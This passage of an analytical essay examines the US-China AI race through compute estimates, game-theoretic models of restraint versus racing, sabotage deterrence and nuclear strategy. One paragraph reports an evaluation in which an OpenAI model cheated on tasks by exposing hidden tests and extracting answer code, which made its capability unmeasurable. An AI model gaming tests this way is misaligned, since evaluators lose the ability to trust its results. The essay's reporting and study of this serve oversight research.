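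Chip purchases are partly visible too. Legal sales appear in company accounts and customs records, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses to estimate that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Smuggled chips leave fainter traces, such as mismatched trade records. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

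Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a likely range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggling would be a minor source of China's AI compute at the low end of that range and the source of most of it at the high end. The estimate combines a count of chips that indictments and journalists said had gone missing during export with a calculation that multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each seemed to sell. Most of the spread comes from uncertainty about the share of smuggling that is detected, which the report puts between 10 and 80 percent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses compute unless sellers and cloud companies identify their customers, and says one can only hope that the government has a better secret estimate.

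### Algorithms, unreleased models and copied weights

An American analyst who managed to count every chip would find about seven times as much compute in the United States as in China. Suppose, for illustration, that one country's developers had privately learned to get three times as much out of each chip. The effective ratio would be 2.4 to 1 if they were Chinese and more than 21 to 1 if they were American. Satellite pictures would look the same in either case, because a better training method consists of a few pages of code and what some engineers know.

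Unreleased models are hidden in much the same way. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it the following April, and in between outsiders had little but the company's own test scores. OpenAI chose to disclose the model before releasing it, but a government program would not have to, and neither would a company that had stopped publishing, as Claudia Plattner feared some Chinese companies had.

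Competition can narrow the gap between internal and public models. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, writes in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that companies used to sometimes hold back finished models for many months, whereas outside testing now lasts between a few days and a few weeks. He regards this as corner-cutting, but it also makes a rival's latest commercial product a better guide than before to what the rival has in the laboratory, at least until a government keeps a model off the market.

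Stealing model weights, unlike stealing a ship, leaves the owner with the original, so the victim and other countries may not notice the theft. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Brundage thinks leading companies are far from able to stop a capable state from stealing weights. The thief also needs compute, so chip counts remain useful, though 81,000 chips provide a lot of compute for a government that only wants to search a rival's software for flaws.

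### Evaluators who had access

Letting an expert examine the model helps less than one might hope. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) published results for OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given the evaluators the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning, which is far more access than one government is likely to give another.

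Sol exploited bugs and broke the rules of the tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it put code that revealed the hidden tests into a trial submission, and in another it extracted the source code that gave the expected answer. The result depended on how METR treated these cheating attempts.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent range |
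|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that 11.3 hours would make Sol roughly equal to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so its measurements have become less precise as the models have improved.

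METR still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI reviewed the post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but under their non-disclosure agreement OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on private information. A Chinese official reading the post would have to trust METR, and METR had to trust OpenAI to some extent. Inspectors under an arms-control treaty would face the same difficulty if a model cheated on their tests.

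### The DeepSeek surprise

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem at length before answering. In the company's own tests, R1 did about as well in mathematics and programming as o1, then the best reasoning model OpenAI sold. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a single day, and President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

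The price alarmed people most. DeepSeek had said that the final training run of V3, the model underlying R1, took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export controls. At $2 an hour, that is about $5.6 million. Many commentators missed that this figure excluded earlier research and experiments, as well as the cost of buying the chips.

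Very little of this was secret. DeepSeek had previewed R1 in November and published the V3 report, which included the $5.6 million figure, in December, a month before the crash. Anyone could download the weights and test the models. American investors and officials were surprised mainly because they hadn't been paying attention, or had assumed that the chip controls meant they didn't need to. This suggests that secrecy doesn't explain every surprise, and that reading DeepSeek's existing disclosures carefully would have helped more than further disclosure.

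Outsiders could test DeepSeek's models but couldn't confirm which chips it owned, and some Americans claimed that it had tens of thousands of restricted ones. This uncertainty let both sides of the American debate over export controls keep their opinions. Those who thought the controls had failed pointed to R1's quality, and those who wanted tighter controls pointed to the suspected chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* acknowledged that DeepSeek "may have tilted the board" but argued that China was still short of compute.

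Similar questions arose again with V4 in April 2026. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* had to use technical papers, supply-chain data and engineering estimates to examine whether DeepSeek had trained the model on Huawei chips. The company's plan for a data center of about one gigawatt is known only from unnamed sources, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. If DeepSeek builds the data center, satellites will at least be able to detect it.

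### When ignorance is safer

Hidden progress seems to make a security dilemma worse, since the dilemma depends on uncertainty. The Manhattan Project is the usual example. Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to act, told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models competing firms rather than states, gives another reason to think so. When the risk of disaster is high compared with the profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If firms cannot reliably see whether their rivals have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm continues and hopes that another will quit first.

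Emery-Xu and colleagues built a model in which knowing more can also do harm. Two states race to develop a dangerous technology. Each has a research capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is x − s. The probability that the first state wins is

e^(m(x₁ − s₁)) / (e^(m(x₁ − s₁)) + e^(m(x₂ − s₂)))

where m is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a small lead counts compared with luck. A state whose performance is better by 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6 and 95 percent if m is 30. The winner then puts the technology to use, which succeeds with probability s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to the loser, where η, or enmity, is how much a state minds its rival winning. Failure is a disaster worth nothing to either.

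In a perfectly decisive race, the better performer always wins. If both states know both capabilities, the leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. When η is 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead chooses complete safety. A leader that is only 0.09 ahead knows the other state is close behind, so it chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster.

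A state that knows only its own capability can't see this. If it is strong, it reckons that it is probably ahead and takes more care. A state that doesn't know even its own capability has still less reason to gamble. For a perfectly decisive race with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the model's formulas give these risks:

| What each state knows | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
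| Neither capability | 0% |
| Its own capability only | About 30% |
| Both capabilities | About 38% |

The last two rows switch order when luck matters more. A small lead then gives less advantage, so two states that can see they are close have little reason to cut corners, while a state that can see it is far ahead still relaxes. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' plotted example, which has a slightly narrower spread of capabilities, open knowledge becomes safer than private knowledge once m falls below about 6. Knowing neither capability is always at least as safe as knowing only one's own.

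They illustrate the result with two historical cases. Before Sputnik, Eisenhower had given speed little priority in the American satellite program. The launch showed that the Soviets were ahead but within reach, and the United States put its own satellite in orbit less than four months later, after a failed attempt in December. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear program. It built its first bomb in 1979 and five more by 1990, and no rival raced to match it.

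Sputnik is a better example than South Africa, whose neighbors had no nuclear industry with which to race and so would probably have stayed out whatever they knew. But the rocket that launched Sputnik was a ballistic missile, so the launch started an open race in space and also fed the scare over hidden information about missiles. It is hard to tell how much of the American reaction was due to each.

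The model also treats risk as the chance of an accident with the technology, whereas the security dilemma is mostly about the fear of attack. Its states choose once and can't bluff as Khrushchev did. In the basic version only the winner uses the technology, so a careless loser does no harm. With enmity at 0.9, the loser of a perfectly decisive race never chooses safety above 0.1, however far behind it is. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's carelessness add to the risk, both states take less care and the race gets more dangerous. That version is closer to AI, where the company in second place also releases its models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found the same tendency in an experiment, though a laboratory game is modest evidence about governments.

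Whether opacity calms or intensifies an AI race therefore depends a good deal on m, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a new technology is the next version of an existing one, since developers then know what more effort will achieve. That describes the training of larger models fairly well. It is much less certain that a small lead in AI would bring a lasting advantage, but governments that believe in a decisive first-mover advantage will behave as if m were high whether or not it is.

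### Would a faster race be clearer?

In the same collection as Brundage, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, when every government expects something transformative and none knows how close its rivals are. She recommends shortening this period, since less time under uncertainty should mean fewer miscalculations. She also thinks AGI could help governments simulate crises and see how a rival would read a given move. Her precedent is 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's forces and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

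She assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away and that development is moderately transparent, so that key governments can follow test results and the size of training runs even if the details stay private.

Brundage objects that speed itself is the danger, because companies and countries in a hurry neglect safety and security. He also expects that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right about the date, Kreps's ambiguous period will be short whether or not anybody accelerates, which removes most of the reason to accelerate. If her estimate of 15 to 30 years is right, accelerating could shorten the period by more, but there is also more time to set up the testing and tracking that her argument depends on.

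The argument depends more on the assumption of transparency than on speed, because a fast race between secretive rivals would produce more surprises each year. Kreps admits that a state that opens up while its rival stays secretive may put itself at a disadvantage. She suggests small steps, such as tracking compute and energy use, but these would reveal roughly what Epoch's satellite images already show and would not reveal algorithms or unreleased models.

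Her own precedent also shows that clear knowledge of a rival's forces can be dangerous. American intelligence had an accurate picture of Soviet missiles by September 1961, and in October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, announced that the United States was far ahead. His speech publicly discredited the missile gap and exposed Khrushchev's bluff. Many historians think the exposure was one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending shorter-range missiles to Cuba the following year.

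## How belief in a decisive first-mover advantage sharpens the dilemma

A state that falls behind in an arms race can usually catch up later. But some people who work on AI think the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, could keep all its rivals behind and impose its will on them for good. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the idea widely known, calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage.

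Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote two prominent believers in a decisive advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that those who have superintelligence will wield "complete dominance" over those who don't. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote the same year that democracies could use AI to gain military superiority and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the position the United States held when the Soviet Union fell.

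People who believe in a decisive first-mover advantage often expect the lead to widen because AI will take over AI research. If progress speeds up tenfold, a rival that stays six months behind will trail by as much progress as five years would have brought before. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions reasons for doubt. New designs still have to be procured and manufactured, and spies may leak a breakthrough abroad before its owner can use it.

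Katzke and Futerman add two conditions for a decisive advantage over a great power. The military benefit would have to arrive suddenly, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or step in to stop it. It would also have to defeat nuclear retaliation.

The nearest precedent, the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, did not give the United States a decisive advantage. It did bring unparalleled influence, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025). But Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when the Americans had only a few dozen bombs, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

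Nobody knows whether superintelligence would do more. Governments have to decide before they find out, so their beliefs matter even if they are wrong.

### The faith in attack before 1914

Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, argues that war is much more likely when conquest is relatively easy, though he thinks it was never easy in absolute terms. He argues that a mistaken belief in easy conquest is just as dangerous. He rated European history on both how easy conquest was and how easy people believed it to be, counting diplomacy and alliances as well as weapons.

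| Period | Conquest was | Leaders thought it was | War among great powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1792–1815 | Easier | Easier | High |
| 1816–56 | Harder | Harder | Low |
| 1856–71 | Easier | Easier | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Harder | Harder | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Harder | Easier | High |
| 1919–45 | Easier | Easier | High |
| 1945–1990s | Harder | Harder | Low |

Leaders' beliefs match the amount of war in every row, while the facts match it in all but 1890–1918. Van Evera made these ratings himself from standard histories, and knowing that a great war broke out in 1914 may make a rater quicker to find the belief that would explain it. Some historians, notably Stig Förster, think the German general staff privately doubted that it could win quickly.

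Van Evera gives an example of why the belief is dangerous. Suppose the balance of forces between two states shifts from 2 to 1 in one's favor to 2 to 1 against it. If an attacker needs 3 to 1 to win, neither state can conquer the other before or after the shift. If an attacker needs only 1.5 to 1, the shift reverses which one can destroy the other. A government that believes 1.5 to 1 is enough has reason to strike first, and to start a war now if it expects to be weaker later.

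Germany had two reasons to attack early in 1914. Its war plan required the army to defeat France before Russia was ready, and to seize the Belgian fortress city of Liège within days. Russia was also enlarging its army and expected to finish in 1917. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, had told the Kaiser in December 1912 that war was unavoidable, and "the sooner the better". When the armies attacked, the defenders' machine guns and artillery killed them in huge numbers. About 27,000 French soldiers died on August 22, 1914, alone.

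Several other dangers that Van Evera describes apply to AI with little change. If a small violation of an agreement could be fatal, a government insists on stricter verification, but for the same reason it hides more from the other side's inspectors. This secrecy makes each side slower to react to the other's progress, so a government may suddenly discover a large gap.

James Fearon argued in a 1995 paper that easy conquest should instead make states more careful, because a war could end in total defeat. Van Evera, who cites the paper, accepts the logic but finds very few leaders who ever reasoned that way.

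### The stag hunt with more to lose

In the stag hunt of the first section, a government did better to hold back if it was more than 67 percent confident that its rival would too. Holding back alone had a payoff of 0. Suppose the government comes to believe that holding back alone would mean permanent subjection, and it lowers that payoff to −20 while the others stay the same. If p is the probability it assigns to its rival holding back, the expected payoff is 4p − 20(1 − p), or 24p − 20, for restraint and 2 + p for building. Restraint is then better only if p is greater than 22/23, or about 96 percent.

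Both governments still prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. But few governments are 90 percent sure that a rival will hold back, and even one that is will now build, because its expected payoff is 2.9 from building and 1.6 from restraint.

This can happen even when officials doubt that a decisive advantage is likely. A payoff of −20 can represent a certain loss of 20 or a one-in-ten chance of losing 200. An official who sees only a one-in-ten chance of a decisive advantage, but thinks losing to a rival who had one would be ten times worse, faces the same 96 percent.

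A simple formula gives the required confidence for any such game. Let L be what a state loses by holding back when its rival builds, compared with building too. Let G be what it gains by holding back when its rival holds back, compared with building alone. The required confidence is

L / (L + G)

Suppose two rival governments must each decide whether to build advanced AI or hold back. Let L be what a government loses by holding back if its rival builds, and G what it gains by holding back if its rival does too. Holding back is the better choice only if the government thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is greater than L/(L + G). If L is 2 and G is 1, that threshold is 67 percent. If belief in a decisive first-mover advantage raises L to 22 while G stays at 1, the threshold rises to about 96 percent. A government can therefore become more willing to hold back either because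 it is less afraid of being left behind or because it sees more danger in building.

### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions, both of which the case for racing requires, and ask what else follows from them. The first is that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage. The second is that states put their survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean.

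If both assumptions are true, China has to regard an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centers and chip factories with hackers, conventional weapons or even small nuclear ones, hoping the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the United States might avoid an attack. China might not grasp the stakes, but that contradicts the second assumption. The United States might keep the project secret, but it would be too big to hide. Or China might not attack because it thought it could win the race, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

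Better security for the American project wouldn't solve this. If it kept Chinese spies from stealing the work and erasing the American lead, it would also give China more reason to attack.

The danger of losing control follows from the first assumption too. A system that could defeat every rival army could also defeat its owner's army. Only very rapid progress could produce such a system, because rivals would keep up with slow improvement, and rapid progress would leave researchers little time to learn how to control it. Even an obedient system would be dangerous at home, because whoever commanded it would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the rest of the American armed forces.

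Katzke and Futerman conclude that the superpowers are in a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Each would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would build it only out of fear that the other will.

| What the government believes | Both restrain | Restrain alone | Build alone | Both build | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling behind is bearable | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
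| Falling behind is ruinous | 4 | −20 | 3 | 2 | 96% |
| A two-sided race is nearly as ruinous | 4 | −20 | 3 | −15 | 83% |
| Any race is nearly as ruinous | 4 | −20 | −15 | −15 | 21% |

In the last row, a government that is only 25 percent confident in its rival should still hold back. This is why Katzke and Futerman think imperfect verification could be enough.

Katzke and Futerman's own illustrative payoffs are even more favorable to restraint. With 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a two-sided race and 0 for restraint alone, a state needs only 11 percent confidence that its rival will show restraint to do the same. But under these payoffs, being left behind is barely worse than a two-sided race. That is true only if the race would probably end in disaster, and they decline to estimate how likely a loss of control is.

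An example they give elsewhere weakens their case for restraint. In it, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. On these figures, the United States would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too. If the risk of losing control were 50 percent, 50 percent confidence would be enough. The case for restraint therefore depends heavily on a risk that experts estimate very differently, and it won't persuade a government that trusts its engineers to keep control.

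Aschenbrenner sees the danger of losing control as a reason to seek a comfortable lead. He argues that a country could use part of that lead to work on safety, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. In reply, Rendall and colleagues doubt his assumptions that China would let the United States get that far without starting a war, and that Washington would then want to use its lead for safety.

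The self-defeat argument also does not apply to anyone who wants only a general technological lead. Katzke and Futerman say that the United States could pursue such a lead without racing to superintelligence, and that doing so was still the dominant American aim when they wrote. To Beijing, though, the two aims look much the same, because both require large data centers, better chips and restrictions on exports to China.

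### When the prize outweighs the risk

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the same choice without assuming that racing is ruinous. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety, and exactly one of them develops AGI. The winner gets a payoff of A. The other gets B, which reflects its ability to adopt the technology later.

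If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both also lose c, which stands for the harm from accidents, misuse and conflict.

Accelerating therefore raises a country's expected prize by

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

whatever the other country does. If the rival stays at the baseline, accelerating also costs c. If the rival has accelerated already, both countries will bear c in any case, and accelerating is pure gain. When g is greater than c, both accelerate, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. When g is smaller than c, they are in a stag hunt, and the required confidence works out to g/c.

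For example, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.25, so that g is 2. With a shared cost of 1, each country accelerates even if it is certain the other will hold back. With a shared cost of 3, each holds back if it is more than 67 percent confident that the other will too. If both come to believe that the winner will get 30 instead of 10, g rises to 7, and at a shared cost of 3 both accelerate however much they trust each other. The shared cost would have to be above 7 for trust to matter, and at 8 each country would still need 88 percent confidence to hold back.

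The report by Abraham and colleagues mentions only the prisoner's dilemma in its title, while Katzke and Futerman are sure that the game is a stag hunt. They disagree about whether the cost of losing control of an AI rises with the prize for building it. Abraham and colleagues treat the two as independent, and list this among the limits of their model. Katzke and Futerman think that an AI worth more to its owner, because it could defeat any army, must also be worse to lose control of. They are probably right that the cost rises with the prize, but their argument needs it to rise faster than the prize, and they measure neither.

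Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and both countries earn ordinary returns from weaker AI in the meantime. If each country picks one pace and keeps it, mutual restraint is stable when

((1 − p)/p) × (g − c) < C − F

C is what a country earns per round when both stay at the baseline, and F is what it earns by accelerating alone. With g at 7, c at 3 and a 90 percent chance that AGI won't arrive in a given round, C has to exceed F by at least 0.44 for staying at the baseline to be the better choice. If that chance falls to 50 percent, C has to exceed F by at least 4. So the sooner governments expect AGI, the more the prize dominates their decisions.

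Two countries can both hold back despite the temptation to accelerate if each expects a single breach to end mutual restraint for good. This works when AGI is a long way off and both countries benefit more in the meantime from mutual restraint than from mutual acceleration. Each country must also notice when the other speeds up.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will favor speed until coordination is grounded in common knowledge of the risks. Common knowledge requires each side to know about the danger, know that the other knows, and know that the other knows this too. Suppose g is 7 and Washington puts the shared cost at 10, while Beijing puts it at 3. Beijing accelerates whatever Washington does, and once Washington realizes this, it accelerates too, despite its fears. If Beijing privately agreed with Washington but neither knew that the other agreed, both might still accelerate.

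The model doesn't test such cases, because it gives both countries the same information and view of the risk. The conclusion about common knowledge is a sensible reading of the equations, but Abraham and colleagues did not derive it from them.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then CEO of Scale AI, propose a solution that needs much less trust. They argue that no great power would let a rival win the AI race, because the winner would either dominate the others or lose control of its AI, and the others could accept neither outcome.

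Rivals would learn of a state's bid for AI dominance through spies and satellites, and could then stop it. They might secretly spoil a training run, hack a data center's power supply and cooling, or, as a last resort, bomb it. A government that understands this has no reason to make the bid. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that restrains nuclear powers. Without such a threat, they fear, officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of the AI rather than fall behind.

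In the stag hunt, the threat of sabotage makes building alone less attractive and holding back alone less dangerous. Suppose sabotage always works, so that the payoff for holding back alone returns to 0 and the payoff for building alone is only 1. The confidence a state needs that its rival will hold back then drops from 96 percent to 40 percent. If sabotage works only half the time, the payoffs might be −10 for holding back alone and 2 for building alone, and the required confidence rises to 86 percent. The proposal therefore depends heavily on how reliably sabotage works.

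Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's program, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage of AI "probably won't work". Destroying a data center doesn't destroy the model if somebody has copied the weights elsewhere. The attacker would also have to know when to act. The start of a bid for dominance is harder to recognize than a nuclear launch, and METR could not measure one company's model to within a factor of 24 even with that company's help. A government that waited for certainty might act too late, but if it acted early it would be attacking what looked like an ordinary business.

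Untraceable sabotage is also a poor warning. In an essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller points out that covert attacks undermine any threat to retaliate for them. Training runs also often fail for ordinary reasons, such as bugs, and a government that expects sabotage may blame its rival for these failures.

The arrangement would also require each side to leave its data centers open to attack, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty left cities open to missiles. A company that put its servers underground to protect them from terrorists would weaken its rival's deterrent. Supporters of the proposal can reply that nuclear deterrence held despite many such problems, but nuclear powers developed ways to manage deterrence over decades, and AI companies already guard their data centers against hackers for commercial reasons.

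### Would a rival attack first?

Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which players who fell behind in a race to advanced AI regularly went to war. This is weak evidence about real governments, since players know what the game is about. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful that a country falling behind would attack. Superintelligence is still only theoretical, and they expect officials to dismiss it as science fiction unless there is concrete evidence of it. A strike might not end a rival's program. The two leading countries also have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over an apparently harmless activity. On this point, Rendall and colleagues cite a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on the risk of preventive attack.

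Nuclear weapons don't rule out an attack on a rival in an AI race. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States risked nuclear war to remove Soviet missiles, and President Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be most likely if a country saw its rival's best AI rapidly improving itself. A crisis is more likely to start over Taiwan, with its chip factories, and an AI race would raise the stakes there even if the crisis began for other reasons.

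Katzke and Futerman's argument has a gap here, because it assumes that a government is either fully aware of the stakes or not aware of them at all. Suppose a government counts domination by a rival and nuclear war as a loss of 100 each. Suppose also that a strike has a 50 percent chance of stopping the rival and a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war. The strike is then worthwhile only if the government thinks domination is more than 20 percent likely. If racing would also halve the chance of domination, with a loss of 2, it is worthwhile above 4 percent. A government that puts the chance between 4 and 20 percent would therefore race but not strike.

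Between those figures, a government believes in a decisive first-mover advantage strongly enough to race but not to attack. Washington and Beijing may both be in that range. If so, the race is less likely to lead to war than Katzke and Futerman suggest, but also harder to stop. Above 20 percent, a government that had fallen too far behind to catch up would have a reason to strike.

### Can a lead defeat nuclear retaliation?

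Fearon, writing in the same collection as Mueller, rejects the premise that AI could be decisive against a nuclear power. Before nuclear weapons, the stronger side usually won wars between great powers. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can win despite having the weaker army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent as many people as the United States, but it still isn't safe for the United States to invade. Fearon sees no reason why the extra wealth from AI would change this.

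To give a state a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroys nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, trucks, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment, with thousands of parts and people all working as planned. If it depended on a thousand independent steps, each 99.9 percent reliable, there would be only a 37 percent chance that all of them worked. Nobody could rehearse the strike under real conditions, so even a superintelligent adviser would have trouble showing that its estimate of the chance of success was right.

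The defender can also adapt by building decoys and cutting its command systems off from outside networks. Fearon relays a suggestion that nuclear powers worried about their submarines could keep them in lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani reached a similar conclusion about the obstacles to escaping retaliation.

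Rendall and colleagues object that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. People guessing how superintelligence might disarm them could be like gorillas guessing how humans would defeat them. Fearon's answer is that if AI could do anything physics allows, no defense would be worth planning, and racing would make no sense either, because nobody could safely trust their own government with such power. Katzke and Futerman agree with him on that point.

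If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that holds back alone doesn't risk anything like −20. It might lose influence, markets or a contest over marginal territory. He concedes that better targeting could help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons. But on his argument, the two governments most likely to race could both come second without risking a loss that large, because both have nuclear weapons.

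Fearon thinks that leaders would rarely launch a planned first strike because they had better AI, but he worries about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. Countries' efforts to preserve their deterrents could also be dangerous. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it fears American missile defenses. Fearon suggests that a country facing a near-perfect missile shield might smuggle small nuclear bombs into its rival's territory and leave them there. This would restore its deterrent, but if the rival found one of the bombs, it would probably conclude that an attack had already begun.

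## The spiral model and the deterrence model

A government that discovers a rival's hidden bombs, new missiles or data centers must still judge what the rival wants. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis described two accounts of a rival's motives that lead to opposite policies. In the spiral model, the rival is afraid and wants security, so threats make it more hostile. In the deterrence model, the rival is greedy, so concessions encourage it to demand more.

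| | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| The rival | Wants safety and fears attack | Wants to expand and tests how much it can take |
| The mistake that leads to war | Threatening a frightened state | Giving way to a greedy one |
| Historical emblem | Europe before 1914 | Europe in the 1930s |
| Advice | Reassure the rival and settle its grievances | Stand firm and make threats believable |

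MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a course handout on Jervis's chapter, calls the two policies carrots and sticks. Some rivals respond well to either and some to neither. Often one policy works and the other makes matters worse, so a government that misjudges its rival produces the hostility it was trying to prevent.

In the deterrence model, two mistakes lead to war. A state makes a concession, hoping to satisfy its rival. The rival thinks its threats produced the concession, so it makes new demands, and when the state decides to resist, the rival mistakes the warning for a bluff. Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938, then promised in the spring of 1939 to defend Poland. That summer, according to *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988), Hitler doubted that Britain would fight.

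The two world wars fit the models they are used to illustrate only loosely. Jervis thinks the Second World War would have happened even if each side had understood the other, because neither would have accepted the other's terms. If Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought him sooner, while they had the advantage. Jervis is less sure about 1914. A more conciliatory British policy might have calmed Germany, but Britain could not have safely allowed a German victory in Europe, whatever Germany's aims were.

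Jervis also argues that people who quarrel over the models mostly disagree about a particular rival rather than about how states behave in general. In 1907, for example, the British diplomat Eyre Crowe wrote that Germany was either deliberately seeking dominance or drifting without a plan, and that Britain should resist either way. Thomas Sanderson, who had recently retired as head of the Foreign Office, answered that to foreigners the British Empire must look like a gouty giant who screams whenever anyone comes near. Jervis writes that we still can't be sure whether British policy was based on the right view of Germany.

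### How a spiral turns

In the autumn of 1950, American troops who had driven back North Korea's invasion of the South advanced toward the Yalu River, the border with China. Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that the Chinese would intervene to defend themselves, because he thought they understood that the United States was no threat to them. But as Jervis (2001) writes in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Mao Zedong believed that American troops in the northern half of Korea would threaten China, and he sent in his army. American leaders still thought that China had no reason to feel threatened, so they attributed the intervention to unremitting hostility toward the United States.

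Other spirals follow the same steps. A state does something it regards as protective. Its rival can see the act but not the motive, so it becomes afraid and responds by arming or using force. The first state doesn't realize it caused this response, takes it as proof that the rival is aggressive, and adds to its own forces, which frightens the rival again.

The MIT handout gives a psychological explanation for why leaders fail to see their own part in a spiral. They think well of themselves, so they underestimate how aggressive they have been. They believe circumstances forced them to be harsh and assume the rival knows this. They therefore take the rival's anger for malice and expect that the rival, knowing it is in the wrong, will back down if someone calls its bluff. Patriotic schoolbooks make this error more likely, because people who never learned what their country did to its neighbors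 cannot see why the neighbors are nervous.

A government may understand the problem in one case and miss it in another. India saw why the American advance alarmed China in 1950, but regarded China's attack on India in 1962 as unprovoked and concluded that cooperation was impossible.

Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defense, took the opposite view of the risks. He said that if the United States was in doubt about Soviet intentions, it should build up its arms, because if the Soviets turned out to be peaceful, it would only have wasted money. He was describing the views of the senator he worked for, but Jervis thinks he shared them. The argument leaves out the possibility that a peaceful Soviet Union might see the buildup as a threat.

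Jervis thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. His examples support this, but he points out that scholars study conflicts much more than peaceful relations, so we know little about how well friendly states judge each other's intentions.

### Tragedy or blunder

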